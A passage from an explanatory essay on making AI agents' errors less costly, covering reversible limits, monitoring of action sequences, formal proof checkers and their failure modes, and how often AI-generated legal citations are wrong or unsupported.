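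Limits can also make mistakes reversible. Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 files and 100 of the deletions are mistakes. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, and their owners notice 95 of the mistakes in that time, five files are permanently lost. The agent's failure rate is still 1 percent, but the rate of permanent loss is 0.05 percent. A data leak can't be reversed this way.

Physical barriers can also reduce failures without improving the component. If a fence beside a railway makes people on the track 100 times rarer, the train's obstacle detector will miss 100 times fewer of them. All these measures depend on someone having foreseen the harm. A cap on refunds doesn't stop an agent from insulting a customer, and many small permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.

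### When a program can check everything

For a few tasks, a program can reject every wrong output. A proof checker, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 100. The system can keep running the model until the checker accepts a proof, which takes 100 attempts on average. The model's 99 percent failure rate increases the computing time needed, but no invalid proof reaches the user.

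Retrying is much riskier when the checker sometimes accepts invalid proofs. Suppose one attempt in 100 produced a valid proof and the checker accepted one invalid proof in 1,000. Then 10,000 attempts would yield 100 valid proofs and about ten invalid ones that passed the check, so about 9 percent of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

In 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written. Readers don't need to know how often the agents were wrong along the way, because a mistake in any step would have made the checker reject the proof.

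People who rely on a proof checker still need to know that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone wrote a version that applied only when n was both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would cover no cases, and a sound checker would accept a one-line proof of it.

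A careful reader can rule out such a slip here, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof uses far more advanced ideas, but a bad definition within it can't make the checker accept a false conclusion. Such errors are harder to rule out for theorems whose statements depend on long chains of definitions, and for programs. If a specification for `next_date` left out the century rule, a program proved to meet it would give the wrong answer for 28 February 1900.

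The checker is also a program and can have defects. Developers have fixed faults in proof checkers that allowed proofs of false statements. To reduce this risk, the designers of checkers such as Lean put the code that decides whether a proof is valid in a small core that people can inspect. A second, independently written checker can check the same proof. Users also have to confirm that the proof doesn't rest on an extra, unproved assumption.

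Most tasks have no such checker. For a cancer scan, there is no database to consult. A program can confirm that a law cited in a legal answer exists, but it can't easily tell whether the law supports the argument. Manrique and colleagues used an AI grader to classify 5,140 citations from their 15 models. It found that 1.6 percent referred to a law that didn't exist, while 45.2 percent referred to a real law that didn't support the claim. Looking up every citation in a database would have caught only the invented laws.
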